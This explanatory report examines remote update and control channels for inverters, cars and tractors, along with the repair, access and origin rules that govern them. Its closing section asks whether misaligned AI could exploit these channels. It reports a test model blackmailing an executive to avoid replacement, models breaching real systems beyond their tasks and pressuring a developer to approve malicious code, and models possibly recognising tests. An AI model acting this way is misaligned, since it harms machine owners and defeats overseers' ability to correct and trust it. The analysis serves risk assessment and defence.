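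Deere's main security argument is against modification. John Deere's *Supporting Our Customers' Right to Safely Repair Their Equipment* says the company supports repairs but opposes changes to its embedded software, because of risks to safety, emissions, data security and resale value. Deere has also warned of "unauthorized hacking of safety controls". iFixit, which publishes repair guides and campaigns for repair rights, mocks this as a fear of "rogue hacker-farmers" and accuses Deere of using environmental law as an excuse.

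Most of this argument does not apply to the settlement because it covers repair. The settlement gives owners tools to install Deere's software and restore factory settings, but it does not require Deere to hand over its intellectual property and offers little to a farmer who wants to write new engine software. People who want to modify their tractors could already find cracked copies of Deere's tools, so withholding the official version from honest owners was a weak defence against modification.

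Deere has a better argument about stolen accounts, though the settlement partly addresses it. Every farmer and repair shop that gets the tools also gets a login that someone could steal, and some of those logins can be used to update tractors wirelessly. The settlement lets Deere check who is using the tools and require an owner's consent before an independent shop works on a machine. If Deere enforces those limits, a stolen farm account would reach perhaps five tractors, while a dealer's might reach hundreds. Wider access would then add many small risks without creating a new way to stop the whole fleet.

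That depends on Deere's servers enforcing the limits better than Kia's dealer website did. With more users, more people would also look for flaws in that enforcement, and some would report them.

Access to lock resets creates a more direct conflict, because a tool that lets farmers undo a mistaken lock could also let thieves unlock stolen machines. The harvesters stolen from Melitopol would have been worth more to anyone who could reset their locks. Deere can reduce this risk by checking ownership before each reset, but farmers would still depend on Deere if the check needed its servers. An offline tool could store proof of which machines the farmer owns, renewed once a year, so that it worked during an outage but not on a combine stolen from a neighbour.

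Even with these tools, owners still depend on Deere for new software. The repair functions listed in the settlement do not include a way to block Deere's remote access to a connected tractor, so a farmer who wants to do that still has to disconnect the modem.

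## What have governments required, and does banning foreign equipment solve the problem?

Households cannot inspect firmware, and even Ruter finds it hard, so much of the protection has to come from law. Some governments limit who may command a machine remotely (access rules). Others regulate how makers develop and release software (process rules), or exclude equipment based on where it or its maker comes from (origin rules). Origin rules caused most of the argument in 2026, because China has about 80% of the world's manufacturing capacity for solar and battery inverters.

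### Rules on access

Since May 2025, Lithuania has barred manufacturers based in countries it considers a security threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar parks, wind parks and batteries above 100 kilowatts. Owners may keep Chinese inverters but must cut off the manufacturer's access to the controls, for example with a local gateway.

In May 2026 the law began to apply to existing plants, some of which need new equipment to comply, according to the IEA. Few other restrictions cover machines already installed. But the threshold leaves out homes, although ten thousand houses with 10-kilowatt systems have as much capacity as a 100-megawatt solar park.

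India took a milder approach in 2025, requiring inverters supported by its rooftop solar scheme to send data only to servers in India. This makes it easier for Indian authorities to inspect or shut down a server, but a manufacturer's engineers can still run it from another country. Yutong keeps its European data in Frankfurt, but Ruter still concluded that the company could in theory stop a bus.

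### Rules on process

Carmakers in the European Union and Japan must follow two UN regulations, Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and Regulation 156 on software updates. In the EU, both have applied to all new cars since July 2024. Under Regulation 155, a national authority checks how the carmaker manages risks in its own servers as well as in its cars. The carmaker must consider threats that include employees abusing their access. Its certificate lasts at most three years, and it must report on attacks at least once a year.

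The regulations leave most of the details to the manufacturer. Neither specifies how many people must approve a release or how small the first group in a staged rollout should be, so a company could have thorough documentation and still let one employee send an update to every car.

The United States does not use these regulations, and its road-safety regulator's cybersecurity advice is voluntary. Faulty updates from Rivian and Jeep reached American drivers, although it is unclear whether a European audit would have prevented either.

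In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to file details of each update with the authorities before sending it, and not to use updates to hide defects. Chinese national standards similar to the UN regulations have applied to new models since January 2026. Filing probably discourages careless releases. It is less useful against hidden code, because the filing describes what the maker believes the update does.

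Inverters have had no equivalent of the UN regulations. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products that contain software but exempts cars, will fill much of this gap. From December 2027, makers may not put products with known exploitable flaws on the EU market, and they will normally have to supply security fixes for at least five years. Most inverter makers will probably be able to assess their own compliance.

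One part of the Act, the duty to report, has applied since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours. National agencies could use these reports to tell owners like Ruter which updates are urgent.

The Act also requires automatic security updates by default where they suit the product, with an easy way to opt out. An opt-out like this might have helped the German Deye owners who tried to refuse an update. But because updates are on by default, makers will still be able to change the software on most inverters remotely. European lawmakers evidently considered unfixed flaws a bigger danger than the update channel.

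### Rules on origin

The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, focuses on who writes and maintains a car's software. From model year 2027, carmakers may not sell passenger cars in the United States if companies tied to China or Russia supplied the software for outside communication or automated driving. A similar ban on communication hardware follows in model year 2030. Carmakers can keep Chinese code written before 17 March 2026, but only if no Chinese or Russian company maintains it after that date. Carmakers under Chinese control need special permission to sell connected cars in the United States, even those they build in America. The rule does not cover buses, heavy trucks or tractors.

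The United States restricts inverters according to where they are made. Most electronic devices need authorisation from the communications regulator, the FCC, before anyone can import or sell them, and equipment on its Covered List cannot get it. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added inverters produced in any foreign country, "regardless of the nationality of the producer." A group of security agencies convened by the White House had found that these inverters posed two unacceptable risks, a dependence on foreign supply that could disrupt the economy and a cybersecurity threat to critical infrastructure. Makers can ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for an exemption.

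The listing affects only new models. The FCC's *FACT SHEET* (2026) explains that shops can still import and sell models the agency has already authorised, and that owners can keep using their existing inverters. The listing doesn't affect federal government purchases either, although a defence law passed in December 2025 bars spending its funds on inverters from China and some other countries.

In August, the FCC extended the listing to wired inverters and added an exemption. *FCC removes eligible 45X inverters from foreign ban, includes wired ones* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the agency now treats inverters as domestic if they qualify for Section 45X, a tax credit for manufacturing in the United States. Previously, at least 65% of an inverter's content had to be American.

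Where an inverter is made is a poor guide to who controls it afterwards. The listing covers a new model that a German company builds in Kassel, or that an American company builds in Mexico, even if only Germans or Americans can log in to its cloud. The tax credit is a slightly better guide because a 2025 law bars companies under Chinese control from claiming it, but an inverter can qualify without anyone checking how many employees can switch it off.

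### The EU's funding limits

The European Commission looks at ownership instead. In April 2026 it adopted guidance that denies EU funding to new projects using inverters from "high-risk" suppliers. These include companies ultimately owned or controlled from a high-risk country, according to *EU moves to restrict EU-backed financing for projects using high-risk inverters*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. The high-risk countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but only China is a major supplier of inverters.

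The limits apply to loans from the European Investment Bank and can extend to commercial loans that rely on EU guarantees. Pacheco (2026), in *EU moves to ban high-risk inverters from China over cybersecurity threats*, reports that the Commission did not need a new law because it is using its existing funding powers. Projects can still use Japanese, South Korean, Swiss and American inverters.

According to CMS, 1 November 2026 was the cut-off for projects already under way, though news reports often describe it as the day the ban began or the deadline for removing Chinese inverters. A project with a Chinese inverter could keep its EU funding if its backers had notified the Commission by 1 May and it was ready for approval by 1 November. Even then, the Commission could ask for extra security measures. Projects outside the EU that do not connect to its grid have until 15 April 2027. Euronews'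 *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reported in September that investors and the solar industry had asked for more time and the Commission had refused.

Owners do not have to replace inverters in projects that are already funded, but they may have to reconsider if they refinance or extend a project with EU-backed money.

### The revised Cybersecurity Act in December 2026

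On 20 January 2026, the Commission also proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that could restrict equipment regardless of who pays for it. The revision would let the Commission, or at least three member states, request an EU-wide risk assessment of a supply chain. The Commission could then designate a country as a source of cybersecurity risk and treat suppliers tied to it as high-risk. PV Tech's *EU’s revised cybersecurity law targets ‘high risk’ suppliers* notes that the proposal could also force owners to remove products they have already installed. Mobile phone networks would have at most 36 months to do so after the list of high-risk suppliers is published.

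By the start of December, member states had reportedly dropped the plan to name countries but kept the power to ban or remove an individual company's equipment. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine* (2026) and Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026) both rely on Politico, which reported that governments feared economic retaliation from Beijing. A September draft had already suggested this change. The Act is not yet law, and Bart Groothuis, the Dutch MEP who has campaigned against Chinese inverters, opposes the change.

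Judging each company separately is fairer, because regulators could treat a maker that gives up remote access differently from one that keeps it. But it is slower, and a list of companies is easier to evade. A list of brands would miss the inverters that Deye builds for Sol-Ark, or the makers that use Solarman's cloud, unless regulators also checked who makes each inverter and who runs its servers.

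The change does not affect the funding limits, which still depend on the supplier's country. A Chinese maker could therefore stay off any future list of high-risk companies and still be ineligible for EU-funded projects.

### The case for judging makers by country

The best argument for rules on origin is that a manufacturer can replace an inverter's firmware after the inverter has passed every inspection. The owner therefore has to trust the company and, indirectly, the government that can pressure it.

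China's government has unusually strong legal powers to make companies cooperate with it. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Since September 2021, makers of network products have also had to report security flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them, which may be before they have a fix. Chinese officials deny that the intelligence law obliges companies to spy or sabotage abroad. No public evidence shows that Beijing has ever asked an inverter maker to disable a customer's equipment.

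Beijing could also give the same order to several makers, such as Huawei and Sungrow, whereas an intruder would have to break into each company's cloud separately. Chinese makers have more than 200 gigawatts (GW) of inverter capacity in Europe's grid, according to Abnett, Twidale and Chestney in *Analysis-EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*. If the makers could reach 70% of that capacity and the panels were producing at 60% of their maximum, about 84 GW would be at risk at midday. That is 28 times the loss that continental Europe's fast reserves are meant to cover.

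China would have strong reasons not to give such an order. It would ruin an export industry and invite retaliation, and an attack that caused deaths could start a war. The danger is therefore greatest in a crisis so serious that these consequences no longer deter Beijing. Governments take precautions against unlikely disasters of this kind, but they also have to ask how much protection those precautions provide.

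An EU official told reporters that the Commission had relied on both classified and public evidence from several member states. The classified evidence could make the case much stronger, but outsiders cannot check it. The official said that in the worst case certain countries could cause blackouts, which does not mean that any country plans to.

### What a ban leaves in place

No current EU or US restriction removes Chinese inverters already in use. The restrictions also don't stop the number from growing, because most European solar projects receive no EU money. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, estimated that about 80% of European demand for solar and storage is privately or nationally funded.

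Abnett and colleagues calculated that the funding limits would affect at least 14 GW of new solar capacity a year. In November 2026, Wood Mackenzie estimated just over 21 GW for 2027 to 2030 combined, or about 5 GW a year, according to Energy Global's *Wood Mackenzie*. It is unclear why the estimates differ so much, but the two groups may have counted subsidised rooftops differently.

Europe installs about 70 GW of solar a year, and Chinese makers supply about 80% of the inverters, or 56 GW. Even if the funding limits removed the higher figure of 14 GW, owners would still add 42 GW of Chinese inverters in a year. On the same assumptions about connections and sunshine, the makers could then reach another 18 GW remotely at midday. This doesn't subtract any old inverters that owners retire.

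The limits also mainly affect large solar parks, where professional operators follow strict security procedures. The IEA expects most home and small business systems to fall outside the limits, although their owners are the least able to protect themselves. Latvia and Estonia are exceptions, because about 70% of household solar installations there receive some EU support, according to data from Wood Mackenzie.

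Equipment from an approved country can have security flaws too. EG4 and SolarWinds are American and SMA is German, so rules on origin would not have prevented their security problems.

A ban could create a new concentration of control. If most buyers switched from Chinese makers to the same two European ones, each might eventually control 50 GW of capacity. Someone who broke into either maker's cloud could then switch off about 21 GW at midday. Governments that want to limit the damage from one break-in should consider each maker's market share as well as its nationality, but none of these rules caps market share.

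### What would it cost?

Replacing Chinese inverters should add little to the cost of a large solar park, because inverters are a small part of the total. The IEA puts the extra cost at about $13 per kilowatt, which is just under 2% of the total of about $760. For a 100-megawatt park, that adds $1.3 million to a cost of $76 million. The $13 is the difference between average inverter prices in the EU and in China. It may be too high, because Chinese companies probably also charge more in Europe than at home.

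The added cost varies more for small systems. The IEA estimates that an inverter from a maker outside the high-risk countries adds 3–4% to the cost of a typical rooftop system with a string inverter, which serves a row of panels. The increase is about 20% for microinverters and for hybrid inverters, which also manage a battery. For a 5-kilowatt home system costing about €4,450, that means roughly €175 more with a string inverter and €950 more with either of the other types. The European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC), which represents Chinese makers' competitors, gives a maximum of 8%, citing Wood Mackenzie. The IEA compared retail prices and has less to gain from a low estimate, so its figure is the safer one for a household with a battery.

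Europe also seems to have enough factories to meet its own demand for inverters. They could make about 95 GW in 2025, slightly more than the 90 GW Europe bought. But some of that output goes abroad, and the factories don't always make the models customers want. S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) quotes an analyst who thinks factories in the United States, the Middle East and India could supply up to another 100 GW.

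Delays are a bigger worry than prices. Jan Krčmář, head of the Czech Solar Association, told Reuters that installations would fall by at least two thirds over the next one to three years. The association's members include Huawei, and his predicted drop is much larger than any independent forecast. But his point about service is reasonable, because Chinese makers have local offices and technical support across central and eastern Europe. An installer who switches brands has to find new support and may have to redesign the project.

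Wood Mackenzie expects much smaller losses. Its *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026) forecasts 3% fewer solar and storage installations in the EU between 2027 and 2030, and at least 5% fewer in central and eastern Europe, where more projects depend on EU money. The firm consulted more than 30 developers, suppliers and trade associations, some of whom thought replacements could take months to arrive even though factories nominally have enough capacity. At 70 GW a year, a 3% reduction would mean about 8 GW less solar in Europe over the four years.

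These forecasts cover only the funding limits. A complete ban would affect about five times as much demand, so the shortage of suitable models and local technicians could matter much more. Elisabeth Engelbrechtsmüller-Strauss, head of the Austrian inverter maker Fronius, wants to go beyond funding limits and keep such equipment off the public grid. Fronius believes Western makers could meet European demand within a year, but says it needs stronger restrictions to justify hiring the staff.

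### Security or protectionism?

China's commerce ministry said it "refuses to accept" the funding limits and warned that they could damage trade, supply chains and Europe's energy transition. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU called for "technology neutrality" and said the Commission was treating ordinary products as a geopolitical threat. In June, China complained to the World Trade Organization that the draft Cybersecurity Act's rules on high-risk suppliers were arbitrary and discriminatory (Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026)).

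Sungrow told Reuters that it strictly follows EU rules and builds cybersecurity into its systems. Huawei did not immediately respond. Most of these replies are about trade law and fairness. They leave out who in China can send commands to European inverters and how many people must approve the commands, which is what a grid operator would most like to know.

The charge of protectionism is partly right. PV Tech's *EU bans funding for energy projects using Chinese inverters* reported that Christoph Podewils, head of the ESMC, welcomed the funding limits as a chance to "help revitalise manufacturing in Europe". But the EU accepts makers from Japan, South Korea and the United States, which a government mainly interested in protecting its own factories would be unlikely to do.

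The American listing looks more like industrial policy. It covers inverters from close allies, cites the lack of a domestic supply chain as a reason, and exempts products that qualify for a manufacturing tax credit. A rule designed to serve both security and commercial aims may restrict safe inverters while leaving risky ones connected.

### Access or origin?

Rules on access and rules on origin protect against different dangers. In the table, Lithuania's law is an example of an access rule, the Cyber Resilience Act is an example of a process rule, and the EU funding limits and US listing are examples of origin rules.

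| Danger | Access | Process | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An intruder controls a maker's cloud** | Blocked at larger plants, for makers from listed countries | Less likely | No protection with approved makers |
| **A foreign government orders a shutdown** | Blocked at larger plants, for makers from listed countries | Little protection | Prevented in new projects that the rule covers |
| **The maker has hidden a timed fault in the firmware** | No protection | Might be found if outsiders review the code | Prevented only if the maker is excluded |
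| **The inverter is already installed** | Covered since May 2026 | Mostly not covered | Mostly not covered |

Limiting access to the installed inverters is better than replacing more than 200 GW of equipment, because it works within months and costs far less. Lithuania could improve its law by applying it to every manufacturer, since an intruder can use a German manufacturer's cloud service as easily as a Chinese one's. Owners would still need a safe way to install security fixes.

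Cutting the connection does not help if a Chinese maker under pressure has put a date trigger in firmware that a technician installs by cable. Excluding makers that the government does not trust makes sense for a military base or an important substation, where such a fault would do serious harm. Poland is considering a wider restriction. Its state secretary for energy, Wojciech Wrochna, told Reuters that the answer to a confirmed threat "should be a total ban", though he also wanted to balance the benefits against the cost.

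Home solar systems are the hardest to protect because their owners need automatic updates, few would maintain a gateway properly, and a ban would take many years to change what is already installed. A fixed limit inside the inverter would protect these systems no matter who controlled the cloud, but none of these laws clearly requires one.

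## Could a misaligned AI system exploit these channels?

Few machines are known to have built-in limits that no remote message can override, so it matters whether an AI system could gain control of a remote channel and what it could do with it. The argument that it could do serious harm has three steps:

1. A few accounts and signing keys command very many machines.
2. Commands and updates are software, so anything that can operate a computer can send them.
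3. An AI system that held such an account or key could therefore act on the physical world without any robots.

Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that harm is possible. Predicting harm also requires explaining how an AI system would get the authority and why it would misuse it. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on testing AI models for power-seeking, similarly says that people lose control of an AI system only if it has both the ability to take control and a tendency to use that ability.

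No public record describes an AI system disabling cars, inverters or tractors on its own initiative. Work on AI risk and work on update channels seem to have been written mostly for separate audiences. The work on AI risk usually discusses infrastructure in broad terms. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) mentions AI systems that carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers a society that depends on AI for so long that it loses control over its infrastructure. A risk assessment by the NIS Cooperation Group (2026), in which EU countries work together on cybersecurity, is more specific about vehicles. It counts ordinary over-the-air updates among the top risks because an attacker could use them to avoid immediate detection, but the attackers it describes are hostile suppliers.

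### Do the premises hold?

The first premise fits home inverters well. Enphase changed 800,000 devices in a day, and one login flaw exposed about 470,000 of Sungrow's European installations. The premise fits car software less well, at least where the carmaker follows Uptane and keeps its most important keys offline. It fits tractors worst, because a technician usually updates one machine at a time.

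The second premise is true of the commands, but some of the approvals they depend on require a physical action. An AI system cannot take a USB stick out of a safe deposit box or accept an update in a tractor's cab, so it would need a person to do so, and that person might ask why. Makers remove some of these obstacles when they automate approvals to save time.

The conclusion is right about stopping machines but misleading if it suggests much more. A remote channel can only make a machine do what its hardware allows. An inverter can shut down or disturb the local voltage, but it cannot mend a power line or build a replacement for itself. Nearly all the evidence from shutdowns and break-ins concerns machines that stopped, with far less on threats or steering.

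An AI system might gain more influence by threatening to stop machines than by stopping them, because a shutdown can surprise people only once. But the threat would also reveal that something was wrong, and owners could start disconnecting their machines. Disconnecting a machine would not remove a fault already in its firmware, such as the timed fault in the rollout example.

No AI system is known to have made a threat of this kind. The nearest evidence comes from a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic, an American AI developer, gave models access to the email of a fictional company. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried in 96% of runs to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure does not indicate how often a model would do this at a real company.

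One short message can stop a car, but steering it remotely is harder because it requires a live picture and constant corrections. The researchers who took over a Jeep in 2015 could cut its transmission on a motorway, but they could turn the steering wheel only at low speed in reverse. Self-driving cars and autonomous tractors are easier to steer remotely because their driving software is already on board, and whoever controls it only has to choose where the vehicle goes. For now, driverless fleets are much smaller than fleets of ordinary connected cars.

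### An outsider breaking in

AI models became much better at breaking into networks during 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges AISI then had. It completed a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started inside them.

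AISI soon needed harder tests, so it built a network with stronger security and did not plant a way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the two models from OpenAI, another American developer, broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

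These results overstate what a member of the public could do with the same models, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start.

Even so, many of the break-ins at energy and car companies took less skill than Zero Energy probably does. The Polish controllers had default passwords, and EG4's online service allowed unlimited guesses at a PIN. A model that can attack a reasonably secure company network could presumably find flaws like those in Kia's and Subaru's websites. AISI's test is much weaker evidence about whether a model could break into a manufacturer's build server or steal keys stored offline.

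Manufacturers can use the same ability for defence. If an attempt costs $50, even a small inverter company could afford to have a model attack its platform every week, provided the model's developer gave the company access. Fixing any flaws the model found would cost more, and old inverters might never get the fix.

People already use AI in attacks. On 5 December 2026, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described largely automated campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. ("Super Intelligence" is the US agencies' term for the AI involved.) The attackers often take over the accounts that programs use to communicate with one another, which blend in with normal business activity. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and that the FBI named no victims and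 gave no count. An AI system that compromises other systems because a criminal asked it to is not misaligned in the sense used here, although the harm to the owner of a disabled inverter may be the same.

A misaligned outsider would attack something nobody had asked it to attack. This has happened during safety tests, though not to vehicles or power equipment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one.

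That excuse does not apply to a later set of tests, in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

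AISI has since looked for the same behaviour in fully simulated tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will later install, as the SolarWinds intruders did, so this finding is more relevant to vehicle and inverter updates than most results on AI hacking.

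In all these tests, though, the model was already working on a hacking task and went further than its testers intended. Arranging an update schedule for a carmaker is a very different task. The tests show that a model may ignore limits on how it does a task, but they are little evidence that a model would seek out a car company to attack.

### An agent with legitimate access

An AI agent that a maker trusts to write code, release updates or manage a fleet would not have to break in, but its power would depend on its job. An agent that only writes code needs someone else to review and sign the code. One that also chooses which cars receive each software image has much of the power of Uptane's Director repository, and one that sends commands to inverters may need no further approval.

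It is hard to establish how far makers have gone in this direction. Programmers at car and energy companies presumably use AI about as much as other programmers, and 84% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used AI tools or planned to. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, says that organisations are adopting AI agents faster than they are developing ways to check them. No maker of cars, inverters or tractors is publicly known to let an AI agent sign and release updates on its own.

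Energy companies let simpler software send commands. Tesla's Autobidder trades electricity and charges or discharges large batteries accordingly, without a person approving each step. This shows that companies will give up approval of individual commands when speed earns money. Autobidder is a specialised program, not the kind people have in mind when they worry about misalignment, but a more general agent could later take over its job.

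Makers who buy an AI model rely on its developer to notice if the model is misaligned. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affected their behaviour generally. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed this argument in October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of July was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker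 than the published evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The review's reason for agreeing should concern a carmaker more than the agreement reassures it, because if limited ability keeps the risk low, the risk may rise with each stronger model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have passed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

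Testing a model before using it has limited value. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that training may just have taught models to do well on the tests. The AISI incident led to a dispute about this. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised that they were being tested. If the models did recognise the tests, a carmaker could trial an agent for months and learn little about how it would behave afterwards.

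Developers can also search a model's past work for bad behaviour, as Anthropic has done. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three of the four cases of unauthorised access, but the scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

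The search was thorough, but the fourth incident took place in January 2026 and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Enphase's new settings reached most of their devices within a day. A search that takes months can help a maker decide whether to keep using an agent, but it cannot stop a bad update that spreads in a day.

Makers therefore need limits that work before anyone has detected a problem. The FBI recommends giving programs short-lived credentials that cover only a specific task. It also advises that an AI tool that reads outside material, such as customers' emails, should not be able to change system settings until a person has checked the change. Thapa and colleagues recommend similar restrictions, including human approval and a way to undo what the AI system has done. An inverter maker could, for example, let an agent change one customer's settings but not a thousand customers'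 at once.

Several approvals are of little use if they all come from the same model, because its copies are likely to miss the same things, whereas human reviewers may each notice something different. If the model is misaligned, all the copies may have the same fault.

### An adviser to the people who approve

An AI system could influence what is sent even as an adviser, which seems the safest of these arrangements because an adviser cannot send anything itself. For example, a company might forbid an AI system to sign updates but have it summarise each one for the engineer who signs them. If the engineer reads only the summaries, the AI system has a large influence over what gets signed.

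Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a power grid operator uses an AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident records and supplier notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. The person on duty is tired and short of time, and accepts it. The attacker is human, but a misaligned assistant could make the same kind of recommendation without any tampering.

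*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that a misaligned system used inside a company would have strong incentives to manipulate the staff, and might well succeed if the company had no specific defences. Because the argument is about incentives, it does not show how often this would happen. The Mythos 5 incident is better evidence that a model may pressure someone who has to approve code, but that model was acting as an attacker, and the developer had not asked for its advice.

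Ordinary mistakes are probably a larger problem than misalignment at present. An assistant with no hidden goal can describe a firmware change wrongly, and a busy engineer may approve it. Both risks are smaller if someone who understands the code reads every change to brakes or grid settings in full. This review takes up some of the time that the company presumably bought the assistant to save.

### Weak signatures and long-lived machines

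The argument so far depends on nobody being able to forge a signature. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) cast some doubt on that on 5 December, when they announced cryptographic weaknesses that their researchers had found while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, but the companies did not name any algorithms or mention update signing, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that cars, inverters and tractors check.

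Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat on 2 December, but the National Security Agency issued a notice the same day calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The companies did not say whether the findings affect the elliptic-curve mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures. Many manufacturers also use elliptic-curve signatures for updates, so the same uncertainty applies to their updates.

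Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist future quantum computers. No product in use was affected. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK. Anyone can check the attack by running the code to see whether it recovers keys and signs messages.

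If someone found an equally practical attack on a scheme that a carmaker uses, they could take the maker's public key, which every car contains, and use it to work out the private key or forge signatures directly. Locking the private key in a safe would not prevent this, nor would requiring signatures from three of four people if all four keys relied on the same mathematics. The attacker would still have to get the forged update to the cars, for example by breaking into the maker's servers. A less serious weakness might only reduce the time needed for a forgery from billions of years to millions, which would make no practical difference.

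The remedy is to switch to NIST's post-quantum standards, which Anthropic and OpenAI say are unaffected by the findings. Both companies plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027. The switch will be much harder for makers of long-lived machines, because some machines sold in 2026 will still be checking signatures in the 2040s. The average car on American roads is almost 13 years old, Enphase gives many of its microinverters a 25-year warranty, and farmers may keep a tractor for decades.

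A maker can often send an update that lets a machine check the new kind of signature. The machine will accept that update only if it carries a valid signature of the old kind, so the maker has to send it while the old kind is still trustworthy. A tractor stored offline during the changeover would still accept old signatures when it returned to work. If the maker has gone out of business, there may be nobody to sign the update.

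Hardware can also make switching to the new signatures harder. Some chips check signatures with code that can't be changed after manufacture, so a technician would have to replace the part. The new signatures are also larger. The smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's new standards, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. A car's main computer could easily handle the difference, but it might be a problem for a small ECU with little memory.

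Makers can already list which signature schemes each product model uses and which of its chips cannot be updated, even before they know which algorithms are weak. A maker without this list would lose valuable time if one of its algorithms proved weak.

### Why an AI system might not do it

AI systems run on electricity, so one that blacked out a continent might shut itself down. Large data centres have generators, but usually only enough fuel for a day or two. After that they would need more fuel, and eventually spare parts and people to fit them. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI system with long-term plans would attack the whole grid before it could do without human workers.

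This objection is weaker for smaller attacks. A blackout in one region would leave data centres elsewhere running, and stopping cars or tractors would not cut power to any data centre. The objection also assumes that the AI system thinks carefully about its own future, which a system that is only pursuing a badly specified task might not do. For example, an agent told to protect inverters from overheating, whatever the consequences, might switch them all off on a hot afternoon without any plan for what came next.

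Differences between fleets also offer some protection. An attacker who controls one carmaker's servers cannot command another's cars, and even cars of the same model may run different software. An AI system could do much of the work of adapting an attack to each version, which used to require many skilled people. It would still need separate access to each maker, unless the makers shared a supplier or a cloud platform, as some inverter brands do. Power grids are less protected, because one large maker's inverters might be enough to disrupt a grid on a sunny day.

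People can also disconnect machines, or repair them as quickly as the staff of the Polish heating plant did. An attacker that used a remote channel for sabotage would probably lose it within hours or days, so these channels are a poor way to keep control. Repairs protect power grids the least, because a grid can collapse in less than a minute.

Governments have had such opportunities for years but have seldom used them to disable civilian machines. The Viasat and Polish attacks, both linked to Russia, are exceptions. But states hold back partly because they fear retaliation, and nobody knows how a misaligned AI system would respond to a similar threat. Its developer could shut it down or retrain it, which might deter it, but only if it plans ahead. The record of states is reassuring mainly because it suggests that attackers rarely gain much from disabling other people's machines, and the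 same may be true for an AI system.

### Stopping machines that AI runs

Cutting every remote channel would remove one way people can restrain AI. In December 2023, after pressure from the US road-safety regulator, Tesla recalled about two million cars, using an over-the-air update to add warnings and checks to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. If a fleet of driverless cars or autonomous tractors started to behave dangerously, a remote command might be the quickest way to stop it.

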